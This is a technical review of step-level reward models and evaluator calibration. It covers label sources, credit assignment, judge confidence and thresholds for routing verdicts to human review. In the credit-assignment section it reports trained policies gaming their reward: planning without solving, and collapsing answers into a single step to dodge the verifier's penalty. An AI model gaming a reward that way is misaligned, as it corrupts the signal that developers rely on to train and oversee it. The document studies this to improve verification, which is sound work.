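A score of 0.75 on step 3 may mean that the step is probably valid, or that a chain continued from it has a 75% chance of reaching the right answer. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team distinguish the two. Validity is a fixed property of the step, while the chance of success is a forecast that depends on which model finishes the chain. Researchers call a model that makes such forecasts a value model.

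In the answer about Tim's streaming bill, step 3 prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16. Suppose a developer has the policy finish the chain from there eight times. Six of the attempts correct the price, using the word "each" in the question, and reach the correct total of 34 dollars. The step's estimated chance of success is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, even though the step is wrong.

Suppose another chain opens with "Cable costs 60 × 12 = 720 dollars a year". The step is valid, but the policy continues in yearly figures and answers 408 dollars all eight times. The answer key has 34, so the step's estimated chance is 0.

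A search program can use the forecast to choose which unfinished answer to continue, provided the same policy continues it. Someone trying to find where an argument went wrong needs to know whether each step is valid, and in these two chains the forecast would point them to the wrong place.

Some methods score the change in the forecast instead of its level. Liu and colleagues list StepWiser as an example. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time before step 3 and 75% after it, the step gets a negative score even though the chain will probably end well. BiRM and DuaShepherd have separate output layers for validity and the chance of success.

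### Where the labels come from

Human annotators judge validity directly. Lightman and colleagues believe step labels work so well because they show where a solution went wrong, which a model trained only on final answers has to infer. But human labels are expensive, and annotators make mistakes. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out that most of the available data covers only maths, and they generate step labels from formal planning problems instead. Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, which gets its labels from formal verification tools such as Z3 and Isabelle.

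The two examples above illustrate repeated completion, the most common automatic method. A soft label is the share of attempts that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Both labels measure the chance of success, so they mislead a verifier that is meant to learn whether a step is valid. A wrong step gets a good label when the model repairs it later, and a valid step gets a bad one when the model fails later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human labels on PRM800K. Across seven models used for the completions, the hard labels matched the human labels on only 61 to 67% of steps. Larger models did no better, perhaps because a stronger model also repairs more of the wrong steps. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a maths model with 1.5 billion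 reached 65.5%.

The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the same 1,000 solutions. Their hard labels matched on 79% of the steps, with less agreement on longer solutions.

The third source is another language model that reads each step and judges whether it is valid, but that model's own mistakes end up in the labels. Yang and colleagues had people audit step judgments from three 2024 models, counting a judgment as right only if both the verdict and the written reason were sound. GPT-4o was right 66.8% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.6% and o1 96.3%. Even allowing for the strict standard, the choice of labelling model matters a great deal.

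Developers can also combine sources of labels. Xie and colleagues had a judge read each successful completion and discard it as evidence for a step if a later step explicitly corrected that step. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the completions and a 14-billion-parameter model judged them, label accuracy rose from 61% to 71%. ActPRM, another system in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, asks human annotators only about steps where the automatic signals are uncertain.

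### What eight completions can establish

Even for a developer who wants the forecast, eight completions measure it only roughly. If p is the true chance of success, the standard error of the soft label is

√( p(1 − p) / 8 )

With 8 completions, the standard error at p = 0.5 is 0.18, so a label of 0.50 is compatible with a true chance from about 0.15 to 0.85. Halving the error takes 32 completions. Changes between steps are harder to measure. For a drop from 0.90 to 0.75, the standard error is 0.19, which is larger than the 0.15 drop itself.

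For hard labels, the chance that a step gets the label "correct" with K completions is

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance that one completion succeeds | Labelled correct, 8 completions | Labelled correct, 64 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 94% | 100% |

A step is labelled "correct" if any completion sampled from it reaches the right answer, whether or not the step is valid. Sampling more completions therefore mislabels fewer valid steps but more invalid ones. On a hard problem, the policy might succeed from a valid step only 5% of the time. That step is labelled "wrong" in 66% of cases with eight completions, but in only 4% with 64. If the policy recovers from an invalid step 5% of the time, that step is labelled "correct" in 34% of cases with eight completions and in 96% with 64. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that labels from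 completions agreed poorly with human ones regardless of how many completions were sampled.

Zhang and colleagues found that verifiers got worse as more successful completions were required to label a step correct. They tried every threshold up to seven of the eight completions. If completions are the only source of labels, they recommend requiring only one success.

Completions also take a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU-hours to label roughly a million steps with eight completions each. OmegaPRM reduces the computation with a binary search. It tests the middle of the chain, keeps the half that should contain the first error, and repeats, so a 16-step chain needs about four tests instead of 16. The search assumes that completions stop succeeding once a chain has gone wrong, so it will be unreliable if the policy often recovers from errors.

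### Which labels produce the best verifier

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers on labels from all three sources. They tested how well each verifier chose among eight answers and how well it found the first wrong step on ProcessBench. Omni-MATH is the hardest part of ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Accuracy of chosen answers | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on Omni-MATH |
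|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| Completions (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| Judge model (same Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 44.3 |

The two rows with Qwen data are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench overall, but labels from completions did better on grade-school problems (74.0 against 60.9). Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data, and they kept their advantage on olympiad problems even though the annotators had labeled an easier set.

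The order of the three sources is reversed when the verifiers are used to choose answers, but the differences are small and no verifier matched majority voting, which scored 66.2. This test checks only final answers, so a verifier isn't penalized for passing a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer. The Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on human labels did so in 28.2%.

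Some verifiers may be scoring little more than the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four published verifiers each gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. A developer who picks a verifier only by how well it chooses answers will tend to favour verifiers that do this.

To fix this, they kept a solution for training only when the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a verifier trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team trained its released 7-billion-parameter verifier on a larger set filtered the same way. It located 56.0% of the errors in the 259 Omni-MATH solutions and chose answers with 67.6% accuracy, slightly better than majority voting. Filtering also showed that hard labels work better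 than soft ones, a difference that noise had hidden before.

How much this matters depends on how often policies reach right answers through wrong steps. When Zhang and colleagues checked correct answers from a Qwen maths model by hand, they found many with flawed reasoning, and more on harder problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such mismatches are extremely rare on MATH-500. Both findings could be true, since MATH-500 is easier than the olympiad sets and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than a person, checked the MATH-500 solutions. Ordinary rewards may not catch right answers reached by luck. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026), existing reward methods gave lucky guesses about as much credit as sound solutions, and near misses about as little as thoroughly bad ones.

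### Labels after the first error

As the previous section explained, verifiers whose training stops at the first wrong step handle recoveries badly. To measure how badly, Yang and colleagues tested three public verifiers on two sets of solutions that all reach the correct final answer. The solutions in one set contain no errors, while those in the other contain an error that the model later corrects.

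| Verifier | Accepts error-free solutions | Accepts self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues propose labelling a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. Under these rules, step 4 of the cable answer is wrong because it uses the mistaken 8 dollars, and a later step that fixes the price is correct.

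They had a language model, o1, apply these rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 1.7 million samples. The verifier's F1 score for judging individual steps was 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best rival. Part of that lead may be agreement with o1, which also helped label the test set. When choosing among 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem, the verifier picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best rival.

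The labels after the first error account for only part of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one verifier on full solutions and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. On MATH-500, with 64 answers to choose from, the first verifier scored 79.2% and the second 78.0%. When they trained the second on extra solutions to make up for the lost steps, it also reached 79.2%. So on MATH-500, the rules help mostly by getting more training signal out of each solution. The first verifier kept a small lead on the harder AIME problems, but that test has only 30 problems.

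### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

A verifier with accurate scores can still teach a policy the wrong lesson. In reinforcement learning, the developer also has to decide how much credit each step gets for what follows it, a problem known as credit assignment. The usual rule gives step t the sum of its own score and all later ones (often with a discount for distant steps, left out here):

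credit(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(n)

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) propose PURE, which uses the minimum step score. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that score, and later steps get zero.

The verifier in PURE gives negative scores to wrong steps. The four scores for the cable answer (0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90) become 0.96, 0.90, −0.20 and 0.80 when rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

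| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price of cable | 0.96 | 2.46 | −0.20 |
| 2. Price of Netflix | 0.90 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| 3. Price of the bundle (wrong) | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 4. Final subtraction | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Training normally compares these credits with the average for other answers to the same question. If that average is zero, using the sum makes all four steps more likely, including the wrong one, because step 3's credit includes the score for step 4. Using the minimum makes step 3 less likely, but it also makes the correct steps 1 and 2 less likely, much as a reward based only on the final answer would. This does little lasting harm if the same opening steps also appear in good answers, where they get positive credit.

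Unlike the sum, the minimum also gives a policy no reason to pad its answers with harmless steps. PURE gets close to the minimum without changes to the rest of the training code, by multiplying each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

weight(t) = e^(−r(t)/T) / (sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps)

With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, step 3 gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so adding up the weighted scores gives almost exactly the last column of the table.

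One of their training examples shows how the sum can reward planning over solving. A model took nine steps to answer a question about rotating a complex number, and the first three only planned the solution. Under the sum, the planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credit, including a correct one that the verifier had scored at 0.90. Policies trained with the sum learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Under the minimum, all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step received the lowest.

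With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80 the policy averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked final answers. It also needed about 30% as many updates as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Policies trained on step scores alone still went wrong later (see the section on optimisation).

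Cheng and colleagues got their best result, 53.3%, by adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems. For this model, nearly all the gain comes from one small benchmark, AMC23. Without it, the three methods score within a point of each other. The mixture also came first for two other base models, where the gain over checked answers alone was more evenly spread across benchmarks.

The baseline subtracted during training can also cause failures. When Cheng and colleagues used the other answers' average score per step as the baseline, the penalty grew with the number of steps, so the policy learned to write its entire answer as a single step. This left the verifier with nothing to compare. Calculating the baseline per token avoided the problem.

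The type of reward also affects which mistakes remain. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on step rewards, outcome rewards and mixtures of the two, and used GPT-4o to classify the errors. Step rewards alone often led to long chains that contradicted themselves, although each step looked plausible. Outcome rewards alone led to more faulty derivations and arithmetic. Mixed rewards produced fewer severe errors. These results may not hold for larger models.

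### When the answers come from reasoning models

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Qwen team's verifier could guide reasoning models. At each step, the answering model wrote five continuations and the program kept the one the verifier scored highest. The table shows accuracy without and with this guidance.

| Answering model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
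|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 → 0.484 | 0.74 → 0.728 | 0.34 → 0.298 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.47 → 0.461 | 0.72 → 0.700 | 0.15 → 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.24 → 0.415 | 0.54 → 0.494 | 0.15 → 0.140 |
| **Standard maths models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.30 → 0.364 | 0.66 → 0.688 | 0.24 → 0.251 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.17 → 0.246 | 0.40 → 0.546 | 0.11 → 0.162 |
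| NuminaMath-7B | 0.19 → 0.216 | 0.43 → 0.522 | 0.10 → 0.147 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.11 → 0.188 | 0.36 → 0.480 | 0.11 → 0.195 |

Guidance helped the standard models in all 12 cases and hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine. In the ninth, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B gained more than 17 points on OlympiadBench, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that guidance consistently fails for reasoning models. Many of the losses are only one or two points, so it is safer to conclude that guidance usually added computation without benefiting these models.

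To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues trained probes to predict the verifier's score from its activations at each layer. For standard solutions, the probes could predict the score only in the later half of the network. For chains from reasoning models, they could explain more than 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onwards. Early layers mostly represent the surface of a text, so the verifier may be scoring these chains largely by their style.

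They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At layer 15 of 28, they found 50 features that were reliably more active on text from reasoning models. Ten of these responded to mathematical content, and the other 40 to things like spacing, punctuation and unusual characters.

This is weaker evidence than the 80% figure suggests. Dontsov and colleagues selected the features because they distinguish the two kinds of text, which differ visibly in layout, so many formatting features would turn up even in a verifier whose scores did not depend on formatting. Switching those features off and rescoring the steps would test whether they affect the scores, but the paper does not report doing this. It also covers only one verifier.

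The division into steps could be another cause. The program ended a step at each blank line, and in a reasoning model's output the text between two blank lines may be a passing doubt with nothing to verify. Yang and colleagues have some evidence that training data matters more. For each of 30 AIME problems, they had verifiers choose among ten answers from a small reasoning model, at most two of which were correct. The Qwen verifier chose correctly for 10 problems when they split the text at blank lines and for 11 when they split it at words that signal reflection. Their own verifier, trained on self-correcting chains, chose correctly for 15 problems with the first split and 16 with the second.

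### Code, agents and long reasoning

Developers can also get step labels for code by running it. CodePRM, described in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, combines search over possible steps with feedback from execution. Code-specific training may not always be necessary, though. Chen and colleagues found that verifiers trained on maths did about as well on code generation as verifiers made for code.

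With agents, it is harder to say what makes a step valid. Opening the wrong web page and emailing the wrong person are both mistakes, but only the first can be undone. AgentPRM, which Liu and colleagues describe, therefore predicts the chance of success and how much each action changes it. Its training tasks include online shopping and text-based games. For web navigation, Web-Shepherd combines human oversight with automatic checks.

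ReasonFlux-PRM scores each step of a long reasoning chain for quality and coherence, and separately scores the chain's overall strategy. A chain with a sound strategy can therefore still score well when one of its steps explores a dead end and scores poorly.

### Checks to run before relying on step scores

A user can test a verifier on a few hundred chains from the policy it will judge. Published test sets are a poor substitute if that policy is a reasoning model.

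1. **First-error location.** Have people mark the first wrong step in each chain, or mark the chain as flawless. Take the first step that scores below 0.5 as the verifier's answer, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does. Report accuracy on flawed and flawless chains separately, and list the flawed chains with correct answers as their own group. With 100 chains in a group, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five points.

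2. **Score by step position.** Count how often the lowest score falls on the last step, and compare that with how often people found the first error there. If the verifier's figure is much higher, it is probably scoring the answer more than the reasoning. Then average the scores at each position over the flawless chains. A steady fall towards the end means that the verifier penalises length.

3. **Chains that correct themselves.** Collect chains with correct answers, some free of errors and some with an error that the model later fixes, and compare how often the verifier accepts each kind. If it rejects many of the corrected chains, look at the individual scores. A low score on the correcting step means that the verifier has not recognised the correction, and it needs different training data. If only the original error scores low, the minimum or the product is causing the rejection, and the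 user can change the aggregation rule.

4. **Formatting.** Change the spacing and punctuation inside the steps while keeping the words, the mathematics and the step boundaries the same. If the scores move by more than the usual gap between good and bad steps, the verifier can't be trusted to compare answers from models with different writing styles.

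## Whether a score can be read as a confidence

An evaluator can rank answers well even if its scores misrepresent how likely its verdicts are to be right. This doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores. But a developer who wants people to review the doubtful verdicts needs to know whether nine in ten verdicts with a score of 0.9 are right.

### Measuring calibration

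An evaluator is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

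ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |, summed over bins b

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at a confidence of 0.9, of which 72 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 58 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.18 and 0.02, and each group contains half the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10.

A low ECE does not make a confidence useful. This judge is right 130 times out of 200, so replacing every confidence with 0.65 would bring the ECE to zero, but the confidences would no longer help separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out this weakness of the measure. The AUROC measures that separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The judge's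 AUROC is 0.58, while a constant confidence gives 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and this separation, and lower is better.

The risk-coverage curve is the most direct tool for deciding which verdicts people should review. Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted without review, and risk is the error rate among them. Accepting all 200 verdicts gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 35%. Accepting only those with a confidence of 0.9 gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 28%. If the developer corrects the two confidences to 0.72 and 0.58, the ECE falls to zero, but the curve doesn't change because the verdicts stay in the same order. Calibration lets a user read the risk from the score, but lowering the risk at a given coverage requires scores that better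 separate correct verdicts from wrong ones.

### Scalar reward models

Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so it is unsafe to use one cut-off across prompts to decide which answers go to human review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore concludes that routing or safety checks need an added calibration step.

The difference between two scores can be read as a probability, but only the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. In the example of Tim's streaming bill, a lead of 0.8 over one other answer meant a 69% chance of being preferred. With the same lead over each of three other answers, the extended formula gives an answer only a 43% chance of being the best of the four. A large difference also doesn't mean the preferred answer is right, because both answers may be wrong.

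*RewardUQ* (2026) measured how well such differences are calibrated. The study trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on the first RewardBench, where the ECE typically stayed below 0.10. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers had first discarded training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data. The smaller models gave most pairs a probability close to 0.5 and were slightly overconfident about the rest.

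Anyone who repeats this measurement should count every pair in both orders. If the data always list the preferred answer first, "the first answer is better" is always true, and every bin shows 100% accuracy.

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several output layers and measure how much their scores disagree. The arbitrary offset is a problem here too, because if one layer scores both answers five points higher than another does, the estimated uncertainty is high even when the two layers agree completely about the preference. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training term that keeps each layer's scores centred on zero. None of the four uncertainty methods in the study was consistently best. Those that trained only a new output layer did much better when they started from a model already trained as a reward model.

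Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested published reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out the Ties domain. For each prompt, they converted the scores of the four answers into probabilities that each answer was the best. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. This correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and following precise instructions, where a small slip can make an answer entirely wrong. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, since a model that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than five points on average. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities will stay calibrated on harder material.

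### Four confidence signals from a generative judge

A developer can estimate a generative judge's confidence by reading the probability of the verdict token, asking the judge to state a confidence, measuring how often repeated samples agree, or training a probe on the judge's activations. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared the last three methods on judges that reason before they decide. Their probe estimates the chance that the judge's verdict is right, unlike the probes described earlier, which replaced the verdict.

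The researchers trained each probe on labelled pairs from the PPE benchmark and tested it on two benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows the ECE. "Agreement" is the share of ten sampled verdicts that matched the most common one, and J1 is a family of models fine-tuned as judges.

| Judge | JudgeBench: stated | Agreement | Probe | RewardBench: stated | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
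| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.249 | 0.128 |

The probe had the lowest error for every judge on JudgeBench, but on RewardBench its error was higher than that of stated confidence for every judge. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to RewardBench being easier. A judge that always states high confidence is usually right there, while the probes still give cautious estimates. For the smaller J1 Llama judge, the error of stated confidence was 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench. A developer who checks stated confidence only on easy cases will trust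 it too much on hard ones, which most need review.

Measuring confidence by agreement between samples takes about ten times as much compute as a single verdict, and on JudgeBench it did worse than stated confidence for half of these judges. The Llama judges' samples matched too often, which made those judges look overconfident, while some Qwen judges looked underconfident.

The probe's advantage over stated confidence is smaller for separating correct verdicts from wrong ones than for calibration. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, while stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. For six of the seven, the probe was ahead by less than three points or behind. For the plain Llama 8B judge, the probe cut the ECE from 0.188 to 0.119 but had an AUROC of 0.52, so a review queue sorted by that probe would be close to random. These probes mostly correct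 the general level of confidence and only slightly improve a developer's ability to find wrong verdicts.

### Why the verdict token can hide doubt

In the same comparison, a measure based on the judge's token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.64. Xu (2026) offers an explanation in *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of fact-checking judges that can label a claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Xu asked whether judges that chose "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence conflicted had come close to choosing "conflicting".

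Xu had the open model gpt-oss-120b write its reasoning and then its verdict, and recorded the probability of the verdict's first token. The lowest probability across 279 responses was 0.99998. In 57 of those responses, the model had picked one side of evidence that the dataset labels as conflicting, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens in any of the 57. The model's reasoning has already reached a decision by the time it writes the verdict. The high probability therefore indicates that the verdict matches the reasoning, but carries almost no information about whether the reasoning is right.

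This was a side experiment on one model, but other judges in the study also failed to express doubts they could recognise. Xu showed each judge the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether it pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier taken one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The question directs attention to the conflict, so the result doesn't prove that the judges had noticed it while forming their verdicts. But it suggests that asking separately about the evidence can reveal problems that a confidence score doesn't reflect.

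Stated confidence also did not identify many of the wrong verdicts on conflicting evidence. A panel of three older judges took one side on 113 of 285 claims, and 35 of those verdicts were wrong. Accepting only verdicts with an average stated confidence of at least 0.90 left 82 verdicts with 17 errors, which lowered the error rate from 31% to 21%. A person reviewing the 31 withheld verdicts would have found 18 errors. But 16 of the 17 remaining errors were one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence. On claims with clear evidence, the panel was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.07. A single overall figure can therefore hide the fact that stated confidence is unreliable for one type of case.

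When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the variation in its verdicts across samples is a better measure of uncertainty than the probability of the final token, but it can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Predicting which verdicts will flip

If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, the verdict is uncertain in a way that repeating the comparison in the same order can't reveal. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, repeated 100 comparisons in the same order with deterministic settings, and no verdict changed. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of the verdicts, depending on the judge.

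Developers normally find these flips by running the judge twice on every pair. Shaik and colleagues tested whether activations from a single run could predict them. They had each judge write brief reasoning, a confidence and a verdict, then trained a probe on the activations just before the verdict token. For comparison, they trained a simpler predictor on the stated confidence, the verdict token's scores, the answers' lengths and which answer the judge chose.

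| Judge | Share of verdicts that flip | AUROC, simpler predictor | AUROC, probe | AUROC, probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The first three columns of figures come from 534 JudgeBench pairs. The probe worked about as well on 1,802 MT-Bench pairs without further training, which is encouraging because the preference probes described earlier usually failed on new benchmarks. But the quality of the forecasts varies a great deal. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's Brier score was 0.150, compared with 0.234 for predicting the average flip rate for every pair. For the Llama judge, the scores were 0.234 and 0.241, so the probe barely improved on the average.

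For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the scores of the two possible verdicts still predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.743. A saturated probability can therefore rank cases even when it shouldn't be read as a confidence. The judges were also small and reasoned only briefly, so their verdict probabilities may have been less saturated than those in Xu's test.

A developer could judge every pair once and repeat the judgment with the order swapped only where the probe predicts a flip. Shaik and colleagues did not test this policy or measure how much it would save. The developer would still need other checks, because verdicts that stayed the same after the swap agreed with the reference labels only 60 to 69% of the time, compared with 47 to 51% for those that flipped.

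### Step-level verifiers on unfamiliar policies

Park and colleagues tested how well the score from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter verifier predicts whether a partly finished solution will succeed. They compared the score with the share of fresh completions that reached the right answer, using partial solutions from six answering models. They then recalibrated the verifier by replacing its output layer and training the new layer on such completions for 500 problems from the MATH training set. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after recalibration.

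| Answering model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

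Before recalibration, almost all the error was overconfidence. It was worst for the Llama models on MATH-500 and for the two reasoning models on the much harder AIME problems. The overconfidence arises partly because the Qwen team trained its verifier to judge whether steps are valid, not to forecast success, and because the verifier has no information about which model will continue the chain. Scores that are overconfident as forecasts may therefore not be overconfident about validity.

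A low ECE is easy to reach when success is rare, which makes the improvement on AIME less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B solved AIME problems in 0.4% of attempts, so forecasting zero every time would have given an ECE of about 0.004. Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that weights every bin equally, however few chains it contains. On AIME it was still between 0.13 and 0.40 after recalibration. Some of the rarer forecasts were therefore still far off, and a user who relies on an unusually high score for a hard problem should check calibration in that range separately.

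Simpler corrections did worse. Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by one constant, isotonic regression fits a single rising curve from scores to success rates, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. All three give two chains with the same score the same correction, so they help when a verifier is overconfident everywhere by a similar amount and typically fail on unfamiliar problems. The new output layer can use the verifier's whole hidden state, which reflects the type of question and how much of the solution is complete. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also found, in tests with a vision-language model, that the simple corrections were of limited use.

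Park and colleagues' output layer predicts several quantiles of the chance of success instead of one value, so a cautious user can act on the 10% quantile, which the true chance should exceed nine times out of ten. But it learns each quantile separately, so a higher quantile can come out below a lower one, which is impossible for true quantiles. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) propose a method that prevents this. They report better calibration than with separate quantiles, provided the verifier already ranks chains well.

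The practical benefit shows when a program uses the forecast to decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed to get at least one correct answer with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct (p = 0.05), the program needs 90 attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one correct answer (C = 0.99). If the verifier overestimates p as 0.9, the program stops after two attempts and has only about a 10% chance of a correct answer.

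The experiments, which allowed up to 64 answers per problem, showed a similar result. With the original scores, the program wrote about one answer per problem on MATH-500, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 22.8% accuracy. With recalibrated scores, it wrote 64% of the maximum and accuracy rose to 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from always writing 64 answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 83.7% with only 23% of the maximum, compared with 85.4% with all 64 answers. Each correction was trained on completions from a particular answering model, so a developer who changes that model should collect new completions.

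### Setting a threshold for human review

None of the studies cited here measures all three designs on the same items, and their ECE figures can't be compared directly. The figures cover different predictions: which of two answers people prefer for scalar models, whether the verdict is right for judges, and whether a chain will succeed for step-level verifiers. The closest overlap is the first RewardBench, where scalar models and judges both often had an ECE below 0.10, but the models and methods differed and the benchmark is easy. Choosing a threshold therefore requires local data.

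1. **Set the acceptable risk.** Decide how many errors are tolerable among verdicts that nobody reviews, for example 5%. If one kind of error is worse, such as passing a harmful answer as safe, give it a limit of its own.

2. **Label a random sample.** Draw about 1,000 recent verdicts on answers from the policy in use, including those that look safe. Have people decide each case without seeing the evaluator's verdict.

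3. **Choose a signal that suits the evaluator.** For a scalar model comparing answers, use the difference between the scores. For a scalar model filtering single answers, fit a curve from score to correctness for each type of task, and expect differences between prompts to blur it. For a judge, compare stated confidence with agreement between the two answer orders, and add a probe if its activations are available. For a step-level verifier, recalibrate on completions from the policy if the score has to forecast success.

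4. **Draw the risk-coverage curve on half the sample.** Sort the verdicts by confidence and calculate the error rate above each possible cut-off. Pick the lowest cut-off that keeps the risk comfortably below the limit. If no cut-off does, the signal doesn't separate good verdicts from bad well enough, and recalibrating it with a single curve won't help.

5. **Confirm the cut-off on the other half.** The first half flatters the chosen cut-off, because it was picked to look good there. Suppose 300 of the 500 remaining verdicts fall above it and 8 are wrong. The observed risk is 2.7%, but the true risk could plausibly be as high as 4.8% (a one-sided 95% limit), which just meets a target of 5%. With 10 errors it would not.

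6. **Check the groups separately.** Repeat the calculation by type of task, answering model and length of answer, and for cases with conflicting evidence. Send a group to review in full if its risk is too high at the chosen cut-off.

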